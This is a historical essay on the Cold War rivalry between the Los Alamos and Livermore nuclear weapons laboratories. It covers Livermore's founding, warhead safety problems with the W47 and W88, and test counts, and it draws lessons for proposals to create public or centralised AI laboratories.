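# Does rivalry between government laboratories help or harm safety and judgment? Nuclear weapons design and proposals for public AI labs

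## How the United States came to have two nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has two government laboratories that design nuclear explosives. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in September 1952, and for the next forty years the two worked as rivals. In a design competition, the armed services asked for a warhead, each laboratory proposed one, and officials chose between them. The whole arrangement, which the Soviet Union later copied, is called the two-laboratory system.

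People have argued about whether a second laboratory was a good idea since before Livermore opened. Defenders say the rivalry produced better weapons and a second set of experts able to judge any technical claim. Critics think it pushed both laboratories to hurry, take risks and ask for more weapons and tests than the country needed.

Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Some researchers and officials propose public AI laboratories, which a government would own and run to build AI models itself. Others propose a centralised project, a single national or allied effort that alone would develop the most advanced systems. Either plan requires a choice between one laboratory and several. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but that was a few years of emergency work. The two-laboratory system lasted for decades, long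 enough for habits to form and for accidents, quarrels and failures to be recorded.

### The laboratories and their masters

A weapons laboratory designs weapons and runs experiments, while factories elsewhere build the finished bombs. Its physicists and mathematicians calculate how a proposed device should behave, and its engineers build a trial version. Until 1992 the laboratory could then explode it and compare the result with the prediction. Los Alamos and Livermore worked on the nuclear explosive. A third laboratory, Sandia, handled the radars, fuzes and other non-nuclear parts, as the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains.

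The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran US nuclear weapons work from 1947 to 1975, owned Los Alamos. Five commissioners headed the agency, and the University of California managed the laboratory under contract. A General Advisory Committee gave the commissioners scientific advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired it. Congress supervised the AEC through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, under Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted more weapons sooner.

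The armed services wanted different kinds of nuclear weapons. The Air Force planned to attack the Soviet Union with long-range bombers and asked for very large bombs. The Army and Navy, shocked by the Korean War, asked for small ones to use on the battlefield or from aircraft carriers. All these requests went to Los Alamos, and *The Second Weapons Lab* (Ramos, 2020) traces the services' interest in another laboratory partly to that overload.

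### The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb

In late August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than Western experts had expected, ending the American monopoly. A secret debate began in Washington about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from joining light atoms (fusion) and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy ones (fission). The debate covered military strategy, the balance of power and the proper role of scientists (Galison and Bernstein, 1989).

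Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, describes how President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's commissioners, called for an intensive effort, and McMahon demanded a crash programme. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, objected that the weapon would kill too many innocent people and had no military justification. Oppenheimer thought the growing stock of fission bombs was enough to defend the country. Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense to advise him, and on 31 January 1950 they brought him a recommendation to go ahead. Lilienthal had signed it, but when he tried to explain his misgivings, Truman cut him off and signed it himself.

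The decision left open how Los Alamos should do the work. Norris Bradbury, its director, put the staff on a six-day week in March 1950 but refused to let the hydrogen bomb displace fission work. He reasoned that a hydrogen bomb needs a good fission bomb to set it off, so better fission bombs had to come first. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb since the war, thought this approach was much too slow.

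Bradbury and Teller had disagreed for years. According to Bradbury, he asked Teller after the war to stay and lead the laboratory's theoretical work, but Teller declined because Bradbury would neither promise twelve fission tests a year nor abandon fission work for the hydrogen bomb. Teller went to the University of Chicago in 1946 and came back on leave in 1949. Early in 1951, he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an approach that made the hydrogen bomb feasible. This might have ended the quarrel, but the two men then disagreed about who would be in charge.

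The historian Gregg Herken traces Edward Teller's campaign for a second laboratory through diaries and committee files in the *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Teller offered to stay at Los Alamos if its director, Norris Bradbury, gave him a separate hydrogen bomb division. Bradbury told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that most of his scientists would rather Teller remained in Chicago than have the laboratory reorganized to suit him. In the spring of 1951, Teller sent AEC chairman Gordon Dean a 13-page plan for a new site, preferably at Boulder, Colorado. It called for 50 scientists to start and an equipment budget of $4–5 million. Teller left Los Alamos that autumn. Years later, he told Lewis Strauss that he could not decently have argued for a second laboratory while working at the first.

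### The case against a second laboratory

Dean, Oppenheimer and Bradbury all opposed a second laboratory, partly because qualified people were scarce. Bradbury counted 8 theoreticians at Los Alamos in 1946 and 35 in 1950, after four years of recruiting. A new laboratory would need theoreticians too, as well as scarce nuclear materials, and Dean worried that the two laboratories would compete for both.

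Bradbury also objected that the work could not be divided. When asked how many of his staff worked on the hydrogen bomb, he said that in a sense everyone did, and that everyone also worked on fission. He thought ideas grew as they passed between theoreticians, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts, and he doubted that any one person, however brilliant, could develop a weapon alone. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had built the first nuclear reactor, thought Teller had little grasp of the scientific and engineering problems involved in turning a brilliant idea into a finished weapon.

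Bradbury also defended a cautious pace on the hydrogen bomb. He compared the problem to leading a platoon at night without knowing where the enemy is. The leader can send out scouts or order everybody to charge, and in Bradbury's business a charge was likely to end with the platoon flat on its face. He thought a hasty first test that failed could have set the programme back ten years, partly because of the outcry in Congress.

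Most of these remarks date from September 1954, when Bradbury was defending his laboratory against a hostile book, so they are imperfect evidence of what people thought in 1951. But the dates support him. Los Alamos, whose staff had been working six-day weeks since early 1950, exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device, Mike, on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. The new laboratory therefore cannot have done much to speed up the weapon that Teller wanted it for. Teller's agitation and the threat of a rival may have kept Los Alamos moving, but that is hard to test.

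### How the AEC gave way

The AEC changed its mind in the winter of 1951–52 because Teller's allies made refusal very uncomfortable and Ernest Lawrence offered a laboratory that was cheap and nearly ready.

Lawrence, who had won the Nobel Prize for inventing the cyclotron, ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Hacker's (1993) archival history, *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, traces the Livermore site to Lawrence's proposal, after the Soviet test, for a giant particle accelerator to make material for bombs. The prototype alone was sixty feet long and sixty feet across, too big for Berkeley, so the AEC put it on an abandoned naval air station at Livermore, forty miles to the southeast. The machine never ran without trouble. Prospectors then found plentiful uranium in Colorado, new reactors promised cheaper material, and the AEC ended the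 programme in August 1952. That left a large, convenient site that the government already owned.

The staff came from another side project. In early 1950 Herbert York, a physicist in his twenties who had just finished his doctorate under Lawrence, heard that Los Alamos needed more people. He and a colleague, Hugh Bradner, organised an experiment to take measurements during a 1951 Pacific test called George. Fifty-four people from Berkeley worked on it and tested the equipment at Livermore. The experiment succeeded completely, and then the group broke up and most of its members returned to research.

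Teller put his case to Oppenheimer's committee in December 1951, and the committee turned him down. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner who disagreed with the committee, went to Lawrence the same month and asked about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence liked the idea and sent York around the country to get the views of Teller and the other supporters. In February 1952, Lawrence showed Teller the Livermore site.

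The Air Force was also pushing for a second laboratory. Its chief scientist, David Griggs, brought Teller onto the Air Force's science board and helped arrange for him to brief the Secretary of Defense in March 1952. Dean attended a later briefing for a subcommittee of the National Security Council and wrote in his diary, "Teller has end-runned it again." The Air Force was also exploring a weapons laboratory of its own near Chicago, though Griggs had to ask the Pentagon's lawyers whether that would be legal. Within the AEC, Murray accused Dean of claiming that Bradbury would resign if the plan went through. When Murray asked Bradbury, he denied having threatened to resign.

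Dean gave in that spring. On 27 May 1952 the commissioners agreed to ask the University of California to do supporting work for the hydrogen bomb programme at Livermore, and the university accepted a month later. They intended a small role for the laboratory. York's first formal plan was for a staff of 81 who would mainly take measurements for Los Alamos, and Lawrence told one colleague that the laboratory would not be building bombs. Teller saw this as a charade to placate the Pentagon and threatened to quit. Lawrence persuaded him to stay, and Dean agreed to let Livermore help design hydrogen bombs.

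The Livermore laboratory opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 employees, about 50 of them still at Berkeley. Its projected budget was $600,000, while Los Alamos was expecting about $41 million a year. Six days later Dean remarked that it would be impossible to write a specific charter for Livermore, and nobody wrote one.

### Teller against Oppenheimer?

For a long time, people said that Teller and the Air Force, who championed the hydrogen bomb, beat Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC in a single year. A 1954 book by the journalists James Shepley and Clay Blair did much to spread that version. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, Shepley and Blair credited Livermore with spurring Los Alamos by competing with it. Dean, Fermi and Hans Bethe all attacked the book, and the physicist I. I. Rabi, who by then chaired the General Advisory Committee, called it sophomoric. Bradbury replied, in a statement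 reprinted in *Los Alamos Science* (1983), that his laboratory had developed "every successful thermonuclear weapon that exists today".

Hacker, who was Livermore's historian, calls the duel story "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete". The documents in his account show that the founding took several years and also involved Lawrence, York, the university and the Navy. Dean and Oppenheimer both testified in 1954 that Lawrence, an existing site and a group of proven young physicists had together changed their minds. That fits their earlier objections, since York's people came from Berkeley, which meant Los Alamos would lose nobody, and the buildings were already there.

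Both men's testimony needs some care because they gave it at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, where his attitude to the hydrogen bomb was under attack and a reasoned change of mind sounded better than a defeat. Hacker himself writes that the AEC "could no longer resist" the pressure from Teller and the Air Force. So the correction adds to the old story more than it overturns it. Pressure made a second laboratory hard to avoid, and Lawrence's offer explains why it was this one, a small laboratory run by the same university as Los Alamos. Ramos goes further and presents Griggs's friendship with Lawrence's circle as the hidden link, but admits he knows of no records of their conversations on the matter. His sympathies are also plain in an earlier post, *How did Livermore get involved anyway?* (2020), which casts Lawrence as the hero and the hydrogen bomb's opponents as villains.

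Teller wanted Livermore to compete with Los Alamos, but the AEC agreed, under duress, only to a laboratory that would help Los Alamos, and its chairman declined to write any charter. The National Academies committee nonetheless wrote in 2015 that the government set up Livermore to provide competition and guard against groupthink, with a charter to pursue deliberately different designs. The theory that rivalry improves judgment mostly came after Livermore's founding, as a description of a system that had grown up by accident.

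### The unwritten rules

The rivalry had no charter, so its rules came out of the situation. In *Warhead politics* (1995), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sybil Francis asks why two laboratories with essentially identical missions took such different approaches to weapons. She attributes the difference to four conditions: military demand for nuclear weapons, an informal mandate against duplication, support in Congress for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab".

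Dean's worries led to an understanding that Livermore should not compete with Los Alamos for staff or scarce materials and should not copy its designs. The restriction on copying probably did the most to shape Livermore's designs. Livermore could not learn as newcomers normally do, by imitating the leader and then improving on its work. It had to offer something different from the start, which was usually riskier because Los Alamos had already taken the ideas that looked safest.

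As the second laboratory, Livermore also had to find customers other than the Air Force, which already relied on Los Alamos. Its first weapon assignment, in 1955, was a warhead for a Navy missile that was later abandoned, and it worked with the Army on nuclear artillery shells. According to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), published in the laboratory's own magazine, Science & Technology Review, it remained marginal until 1957, when the Navy gave it the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Livermore's culture came to reflect this position. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a press article that draws on Francis's research, describes a laboratory with a mission to compete and to create new ideas. Francis had earlier titled a paper on the two laboratories *Race Horses vs. Work Horses*.

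The support in Congress made it unlikely that anybody would close Livermore for failing, and it began by failing.

### The first tests

Livermore tested its first designs in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini, in the Pacific, in 1954. Their yields were far below what the designers had predicted. The first explosion was so weak that it left a bent piece of the test tower standing, and a photograph of the wreck circulated widely. Hacker reports that jeering observers called the tests "fizzles".

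Bradbury was harsher in private. Commenting on a magazine article in 1954, he noted that three Livermore experiments had failed under Teller's direction because the work was "neither sufficiently detailed, patient, nor accurate". He added that nothing Teller had promoted independently of Los Alamos had yet been worth stockpiling. His comments reflected old resentment. Washington Monthly describes scientists at Los Alamos as feeling undermined from the start, and in 1954 the press was giving Teller the credit for their bomb.

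The National Academies committee saw the same failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapons design. Failed tests are weak evidence of that, since careless work can also produce them. Hacker's description of inexperienced designers trying to rework ideas that Los Alamos had passed over fits both readings. Livermore's quick progress supports the committee's reading. Its fission designs began to work in 1955, and its hydrogen bomb designs began to work in 1956, at the next Pacific test series.

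The failures did the laboratory very little harm. By its second anniversary Livermore had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, double the previous year's. By 1958 it had 3,000 staff and $55 million. This growth can be seen as patience with a young team, in line with Lawrence's philosophy that bright people sent off in the right direction with reasonable support will get there. It is also a sign that within two years it had become hard to do without a second laboratory.

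### What rivalry can change

A second laboratory can affect weapons work in four ways, and each episode in the laboratories' history shows them in a different mixture.

One benefit of rivalry is a wider search for designs. Two teams that must avoid copying each other will try more ideas between them than one team would, and each may see possibilities the other misses. The drawback is a run of failures like Livermore's first. The benefit is hard to judge because it depends on whether Los Alamos would have reached the same designs alone, and how much later.

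A second laboratory can also provide independent checking, because its scientists have the skill to find errors in a rival's work and no pride at stake in overlooking them. But they can do this only if they are given access to that work. According to the National Academies committee, inter-laboratory peer review, in which scientists from one laboratory formally examine the other's work, was infrequent and informal by later standards during the decades of nuclear testing, and it happened mostly after tests had failed.

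Racing means cutting care or testing to finish before a rival. Bradbury feared that a crash programme would lead to this, though the rival he had in mind was the Soviet Union. Racing affects accidents through safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation report hazards, follow limits and stop work. Rivalry could strengthen or weaken those habits. People whose failed tests are mocked at the other laboratory may learn to keep their doubts quiet, but they may also check their work twice to avoid mockery.

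Laboratories lobby for more work because they need projects to keep their staff. If their agency is sceptical, they can appeal to Congress or the armed services, which may welcome news that a new weapon is possible. Livermore was founded because of such an appeal. The AEC's scientific advisers rejected Teller's case for a second laboratory in December 1951, but by the end of March 1952, after he had argued for it to the Secretary of Defense, the AEC was looking for a way to approve it.

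## Submarine warheads: competition over size, and the safety problems that followed

The Polaris assignment that rescued Livermore in 1957 grew out of a promise Edward Teller had made the summer before. The Navy wanted a ballistic missile that a submarine could carry and fire, but the hydrogen bombs of 1956 were far too big to fit. In July 1956, at a Navy-sponsored study in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, Teller said that within five years designers could build a much lighter one-megaton warhead, with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. Bartman (2023), in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, an article for Los Alamos's magazine, notes that such a warhead had to be less than a tenth the size of any earlier one. When somebody asked whether the idea applied to the Navy's missile, Teller replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?"

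Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was more cautious. According to Wikipedia's article *UGM-27 Polaris*, the Navy would accept either half a megaton or one megaton, as long as the warhead fitted the missile and arrived on time. The AEC backed Teller's estimate in September, and the Navy's leaders strongly supported the new missile. Almost forty years later, Teller recalled Mark's performance as "an occasion when I was happy about the other person being bashful".

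*The Polaris program*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history, acknowledges that Teller had publicly committed Livermore to a warhead well beyond anything it had shown it could build. Harold Brown, who was responsible for part of the design, was not optimistic but set to work. The Defense Department and the AEC then conducted a joint study, in which Livermore participated enthusiastically and Los Alamos had only "token" representation. Livermore got the job in August 1957.

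The laboratories competed over forecasts for the Polaris warhead, the W47, rather than over worked-out designs, and then one of them mostly dropped out. A customer who chooses the more optimistic of two honest experts will tend to pick one who has overestimated. Teller's forecast still held up fairly well. The warhead fitted the missile and was in service within five years. The first version had a yield of about 600 kilotons, and a later one exceeded a megaton. Teller and Mark had argued about size and yield, but the problems that followed were with safety and with how the warhead aged in storage.

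### The safety device that stuck

The original plan was for the missile to enter service in 1963 and reach full capability by 1965. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the Secretary of Defense asked for the first warheads by October 1960. The submarine George Washington sailed with sixteen armed missiles on 15 November 1960.

A nuclear warhead contains chemical explosive, which starts the nuclear reaction when it detonates as intended. A fire or a crash might set it off at one point instead. One-point safety is the requirement that a warhead give almost no nuclear yield if that happens. Under the criteria the United States adopted in 1968, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT after such a detonation must be no more than one in a million.

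Livermore had not managed to make the W47 one-point safe when the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 began. The fullest official account is *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987), by Miller, Brown and Alonso, all weapons managers at Livermore. They write that without tests, the laboratory could not develop an inherently safe design. It added a mechanical device meant to keep the warhead safe until somebody armed it. Other warheads had used such devices successfully, and the designers had "every confidence" in theirs.

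Chemical corrosion then set in, and when inspectors sampled stored warheads, the device failed to finish its arming movement in many of them. "A large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore could find no practical engineering repair, so it replaced the fission trigger, the part that sets off the rest of the warhead, with one it knew to be one-point safe. It certified the new design with a nuclear test.

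Commonly cited figures for the fraction affected range from half to three-quarters, usually with a date of 1966. Miller and colleagues give neither a percentage nor a year, so the higher numbers are best treated as estimates. Even the vague official wording describes a serious problem for a weapon whose purpose was to convince the Soviet Union that it would work.

Livermore's own history is more positive. On 6 May 1962 the submarine Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile towards Christmas Island, and the warhead exploded as planned a thousand miles away. The laboratory presents this as a full demonstration of the programme's achievements. It was an impressive test of the whole system, but it gave very little evidence about how many warheads in storage were duds. Even if half of them had been, a single shot would have worked half the time, and this warhead had not had long to corrode.

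I doubt the record supports blaming the rivalry for all this. Teller's eagerness to win the Navy's business explains why Livermore was building such an ambitious warhead, but the hurry came from Sputnik. On the original schedule, Livermore would have had time to test a safer trigger after testing resumed in 1961, although nobody in 1958 knew when that would be. Miller and colleagues blame the moratorium, as one would expect from a report arguing for continued testing, but putting the warhead to sea with an untested workaround was still a choice.

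Routine sampling of the stockpile exposed the fault. Los Alamos does not seem to have caught it either, although Teller said during a dispute in the 1970s that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest".

### Was Los Alamos any better?

Despite its reputation for daring, Livermore produced warheads that needed new nuclear tests after entering service about as often as those from Los Alamos. Miller and colleagues list every design that needed such tests, either to find a problem or to fix one. The list includes six of the 16 Livermore designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 (38 percent) and nine of the 25 from Los Alamos (36 percent). With so few designs, the difference is not meaningful. At least five of the Los Alamos warheads had problems with one-point safety.

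One of the Los Alamos cases closely parallels the W47. In 1959 two accidents with chemical explosive at Los Alamos killed six people. The laboratory had planned to use the same kind of explosive in the W52, a warhead for an Army missile, so it switched to a safer one. During the test moratorium, the designers relied on computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were confident enough not to test the new version immediately when testing resumed, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they finally tested one, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield. Los Alamos had a working redesign within three months.

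The careful laboratory and the daring one each changed a warhead to make it safer, could not test the change, and relied on its own judgment, which was wrong.

The list leaves out problems that the laboratories fixed without a nuclear test, which Miller and colleagues say was most of them. Miller and colleagues also wanted Congress to keep testing going, so they had a reason to make the record look alarming. Six members of Congress had asked Livermore to let one of its own physicists, Ray Kidder, study the same question. His review, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), found that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified and that the country could rely on rebuilt warheads without nuclear proof tests. This disagreement about what the failures implied for the future was within Livermore, and it took a letter from Congress to bring it out.

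### The W88 and the Drell panel

A quarter of a century after the W47, the Navy again wanted to fit a lot into a small space. Its new missile, Trident II, was to have more powerful warheads and a longer range, so that submarines could hide in patrol areas far from the Soviet Union. John Harvey, a weapons specialist then at Stanford, told the Stanford University News Service that because the submarine already existed, the missile had to carry more while fitting a launch tube of fixed size. The engineers ran the missile's third stage up through the middle of the warhead section, which left the warheads in a ring around a rocket motor.

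The two laboratories did compete to design the warhead itself, the W88. The National Academies committee writes that the competition particularly emphasised making the warhead smaller while reliably reaching the required yield, and that both laboratories achieved notable reductions in size.

The most important choice was the chemical explosive. By then the laboratories had insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident. According to *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it, which adds weight and takes up space.

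Naval Gazing (2023), a naval history blog, gives the only account I have found of how the bids differed. According to the blog, Livermore offered a design with insensitive explosive, and the Navy picked Los Alamos mainly because Los Alamos was willing to use the lighter conventional kind. I would not rely on a blog alone for this, but a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also says that the developers considered insensitive explosive and rejected it to save space, and Drell and colleagues confirm that both options were open.

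The W88's safety became a public issue in May 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1990) relayed a Washington Post report that investigators at the Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, feared that burning missile propellant could make the warhead scatter nuclear debris or even detonate. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed" and met all current standards.

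The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, joined by Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work that led to the laser, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Foster's background could have biased him, since the warhead that drew the most attention was a Los Alamos design, but the panel's argument rests on engineering facts that anybody could check.

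The panel worried about accidents while crews were moving or loading missiles. The third stage used a high-energy propellant that can detonate as well as burn. If it detonated, fragments of the motor would hit the warheads from the side, and the conventional explosive inside might go off. That could scatter plutonium and might produce a nuclear yield above the four-pound limit. The panel estimated that a detonation in one typical warhead could contaminate about a hundred square kilometres downwind and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up.

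Nobody knew how likely any of this was, because the data for a credible analysis did not exist. That was a large part of the panel's complaint. Newer computers had made three-dimensional calculations possible, and these showed that the older two-dimensional ones had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was higher than people had believed.

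The panel called for a national review of whether to keep building the missile and warhead as designed or to use a pause in production to redesign them with safer explosive and propellant, but it did not call the W88 unsafe.

### Who set the requirement?

The decision to use conventional explosive was made in 1983, mainly because the Navy wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight warheads. According to Drell and colleagues, the Navy could have used insensitive explosive and kept the range and all eight warheads by accepting a modest cut in yield, kept the yield and all eight warheads but lost perhaps 10 percent of the range, or carried seven warheads instead of eight. Changing the third stage's propellant to the safer type would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent.

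These sacrifices look small now. In 1983 officials thought the safety benefit was even smaller, because the Navy handled its missiles at isolated, protected sites, while bombers stood loaded beside busy runways. The argument had merit, and the panel reported it fairly. But by 1990 the panel thought the uncertainties looked larger, the Cold War was ending and the public expected more safety.

The Defense Department writes the requirements for every warhead and ranks them. Miller and colleagues give the ranking as it stood in 1987:

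1. nuclear safety
2. size and weight
3. safety against scattering plutonium
4. reliability
5. yield
6. economical use of nuclear material
7. simplicity of operation

When two requirements conflict, designers must satisfy the higher-ranked one and lose as little as they can on the other. One-point safety is in the top category. Insensitive explosive mainly protects against scattering plutonium, and that protection ranks below size and weight. A laboratory that followed this ranking would have chosen conventional explosive for the W88.

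In 1978, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee had strongly recommended insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Departments of Energy and Defense agreed to use it in new weapons unless design and operational requirements ruled it out. That exception was broad enough to allow submarine missile warheads without it.

Several people later considered whether to undo the choice. Harvey and Michalowski (1994) found in *Nuclear weapons safety* that safety changes to Trident would only slightly affect operations, especially if arms control reduced the number of warheads on each missile, but would cost several billion dollars and require a few nuclear tests. According to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group, retirements and new handling procedures had mostly dealt with the panel's concerns by 1995, and Drell no longer thought that redesigning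 the nuclear parts was worth the cost. Jacobson (2014) reported in a trade newsletter article, *Nuclear Weapons Council Debating Expanding Scope of W88 Alt 370*, that officials were still discussing whether to replace the W88's conventional explosive while refurbishing the warhead.

### Do laboratories compete on whatever the customer scores?

The W47 and the W88 suggest that rivalry makes laboratories try harder at whatever the armed services ask for. For submarine warheads, that was small size. *The Artisanal Nuke* (Dixon, 2014), a study by an adviser at Livermore, describes Cold War designs as incorporating ever more sophisticated requirements "dictated by the customer". If rivalry works this way, it is neither good nor bad for safety in itself.

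The National Academies committee seems to offer evidence against this. It argues that safety and security systems benefited significantly from the laboratories' different approaches. Its main example is insensitive high explosive, which the W88 lacked. If the committee is right, competition helped to produce that safety feature.

I think both can be true, because inventing a safety feature and using it are separate steps. Insensitive explosive entered the stockpile in 1979, but at the beginning of 1990 only 25 percent of the stockpile had it. Drell and colleagues attribute the low figure to decisions that military requirements ruled it out for artillery shells and submarine missiles. Adoption was also slow for an electrical system that keeps stray power from arming a warhead in an accident. Sandia, the laboratory for non-nuclear parts, developed it in 1972, but only about half the stockpile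 had it when the panel reported. If the blog's account of the W88 contest is right, the rivalry also led to the Navy being offered a safer warhead, which it turned down.

The contest of 2005 to 2007 is a cleaner test because the same laboratories competed under different criteria. The government cared less about weight and more about reliability, and did not plan to test the winning design. According to Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough for a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, Livermore won with the more cautious design, which it had already tested, and Los Alamos lost with the more creative one. Half a century earlier, their roles were reversed. This is only one contest, but its result is hard to explain if Livermore was simply the reckless laboratory.

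The theory needs some revision, because a laboratory can help set the criteria it competes on. In 1956 Teller offered the Navy a warhead it had not known it could ask for. Naval Gazing also claims, without giving evidence, that the laboratories' desire for work was one reason Trident II got a bigger warhead.

Given the same requirements for the W88, a single laboratory would probably have used the same explosive. But if it had objected, the Navy would have had to negotiate, because nobody else could build the warhead. With two laboratories, the Navy can take the work to the other when one objects. However, a Navy with one supplier might never have found out that a safer design was possible.

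### The arithmetic of two attempts

The economist Richard Nelson set out the usual economic argument for a second laboratory in 1961. When nobody can tell in advance which approach to a problem will work, it can be worth trying several at once, learning from the fairly cheap early results, and dropping the unsuccessful approaches before the expensive stage. This argument does not depend on rivalry between the laboratories.

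Suppose a laboratory working alone has a 40 percent chance of success. If two laboratories work independently, the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. The second laboratory adds 24 percentage points. A third would add about 14, and a fourth fewer than 9.

Whether additional attempts are worth paying for depends on the value of a working warhead. If it is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the first attempt returns an expected 4 units of value for each unit spent, the second adds 2.4, the third adds 1.4, and the fourth adds less than it costs. Parallel attempts are also worth less when each is likely to succeed. If each laboratory had a 90 percent chance, the second would add only 9 percentage points to the overall chance of success.

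This calculation assumes that the two attempts are independent. If the laboratories instead rely on the same assumptions half the time, and so succeed or fail together, the chance of success in those cases is 40 percent, the same as with one laboratory. In the other cases it is still 64 percent. The average is 52 percent, so the second laboratory adds 12 percentage points instead of 24. If the laboratories always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

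The two laboratories did sometimes make the same mistake. Miller and colleagues describe a problem with how radioactive material in warheads changes with age, which affected six Los Alamos designs and one from Livermore. When the laboratories tested aged warheads, a Los Alamos bomb and a Livermore warhead each gave only half the expected yield. The rate of radioactive decay was easy to calculate, but its effect on a working weapon was not, and neither laboratory foresaw the problem. The informal rule against copying designs probably made the laboratories' errors more independent, but it could not help where both relied on the same incomplete physics.

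The arithmetic also holds only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Size is easy to measure and yield can be measured in a test, so the better of two designs can be identified on those counts. Corrosion that takes years to appear can't be detected when the choice is made. Having two laboratories improved the Navy's chance of getting a small warhead in 1960, but did much less for its chance of getting one that would still work several years later.

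### More than fifty contests

The National Academies committee counted more than 50 formal design competitions between Los Alamos and Livermore during the Cold War, or more than one a year. The rivalry was not always friendly. Bartman recounts that in the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked to a visiting anthropologist that the Soviets were only the competition and the real enemy was Los Alamos.

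The committee is enthusiastic about the results of the competitions, which put several new types of weapon into the stockpile. The competitions took designs through engineering, manufacture and prototype testing, so even the losing team gained experience. When a test fell short of expectations, the laboratories shared the results to find the flaw. The committee also credits the competition with making hydrogen bombs small enough for submarines.

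The committee relied mostly on the judgment of insiders, drawing on discussions with laboratory experts and its own members' experience. Its chapter on the Cold War does not mention the W47's duds. It also does not try to estimate what Los Alamos would have achieved alone, which is needed to put a value on the second laboratory.

During the Manhattan Project, scientists pursued two bomb designs in parallel, which the committee calls the original nuclear weapon design competition. Los Alamos continued to run internal competitions until Livermore opened. A single laboratory can therefore get some of the benefit in Nelson's argument by setting up two teams, but it may struggle to make them independent. The committee says the Cold War contests worked because the two laboratories had comparable skills and different technical approaches. Two teams that share a director and a set of computer codes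 are more likely to make the same mistakes.

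## Nuclear testing: did two laboratories press for more tests?

With more than one design competition a year, the laboratories produced a steady supply of new designs, and until 1992 they found out whether a design worked by exploding it. A second laboratory therefore meant a second set of designs waiting to be tested. It may also have meant a second lobby against any treaty that would close the test site.

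### Counting the tests

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 tests between July 1945 and September 1992, 28 of them joint tests with Britain, and names the laboratory that sponsored each one. This table counts the tests by sponsor for the years around Livermore's founding and for the two periods when testers expected a ban.

| Year | Los Alamos | Livermore | Total |
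|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1952 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1953 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 1954 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1955 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 1956 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| 1957 | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| 1958 | 41 | 36 | 77 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1962 | 46 | 50 | 98 |
| 1963 | 25 | 22 | 47 |

The 1962 total includes two tests that Sandia sponsored, and the joint tests with Britain fall under Los Alamos.

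The first big jump in testing came before Livermore existed. Los Alamos had set off six test devices up to 1950, then set off sixteen in 1951. Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests*, a paper for the environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, connect the growth with Truman's hydrogen bomb decision and the Korean War. Testing also became cheaper because the AEC no longer had to take every test to the Pacific. Truman approved a site in Nevada in December 1950, and the first bomb was dropped there within six weeks.

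The number of tests per year doubled from 16 in 1951 to 32 in 1957, and Livermore accounted for 13 of the extra 16. This suggests that the second laboratory added tests, but the evidence is limited because nobody knows what Los Alamos would have done with the money, nuclear material and desert land that Livermore used. Los Alamos's own count barely grew until a test ban became a prospect, then more than doubled in a year, so the laboratory evidently had much more it could test.

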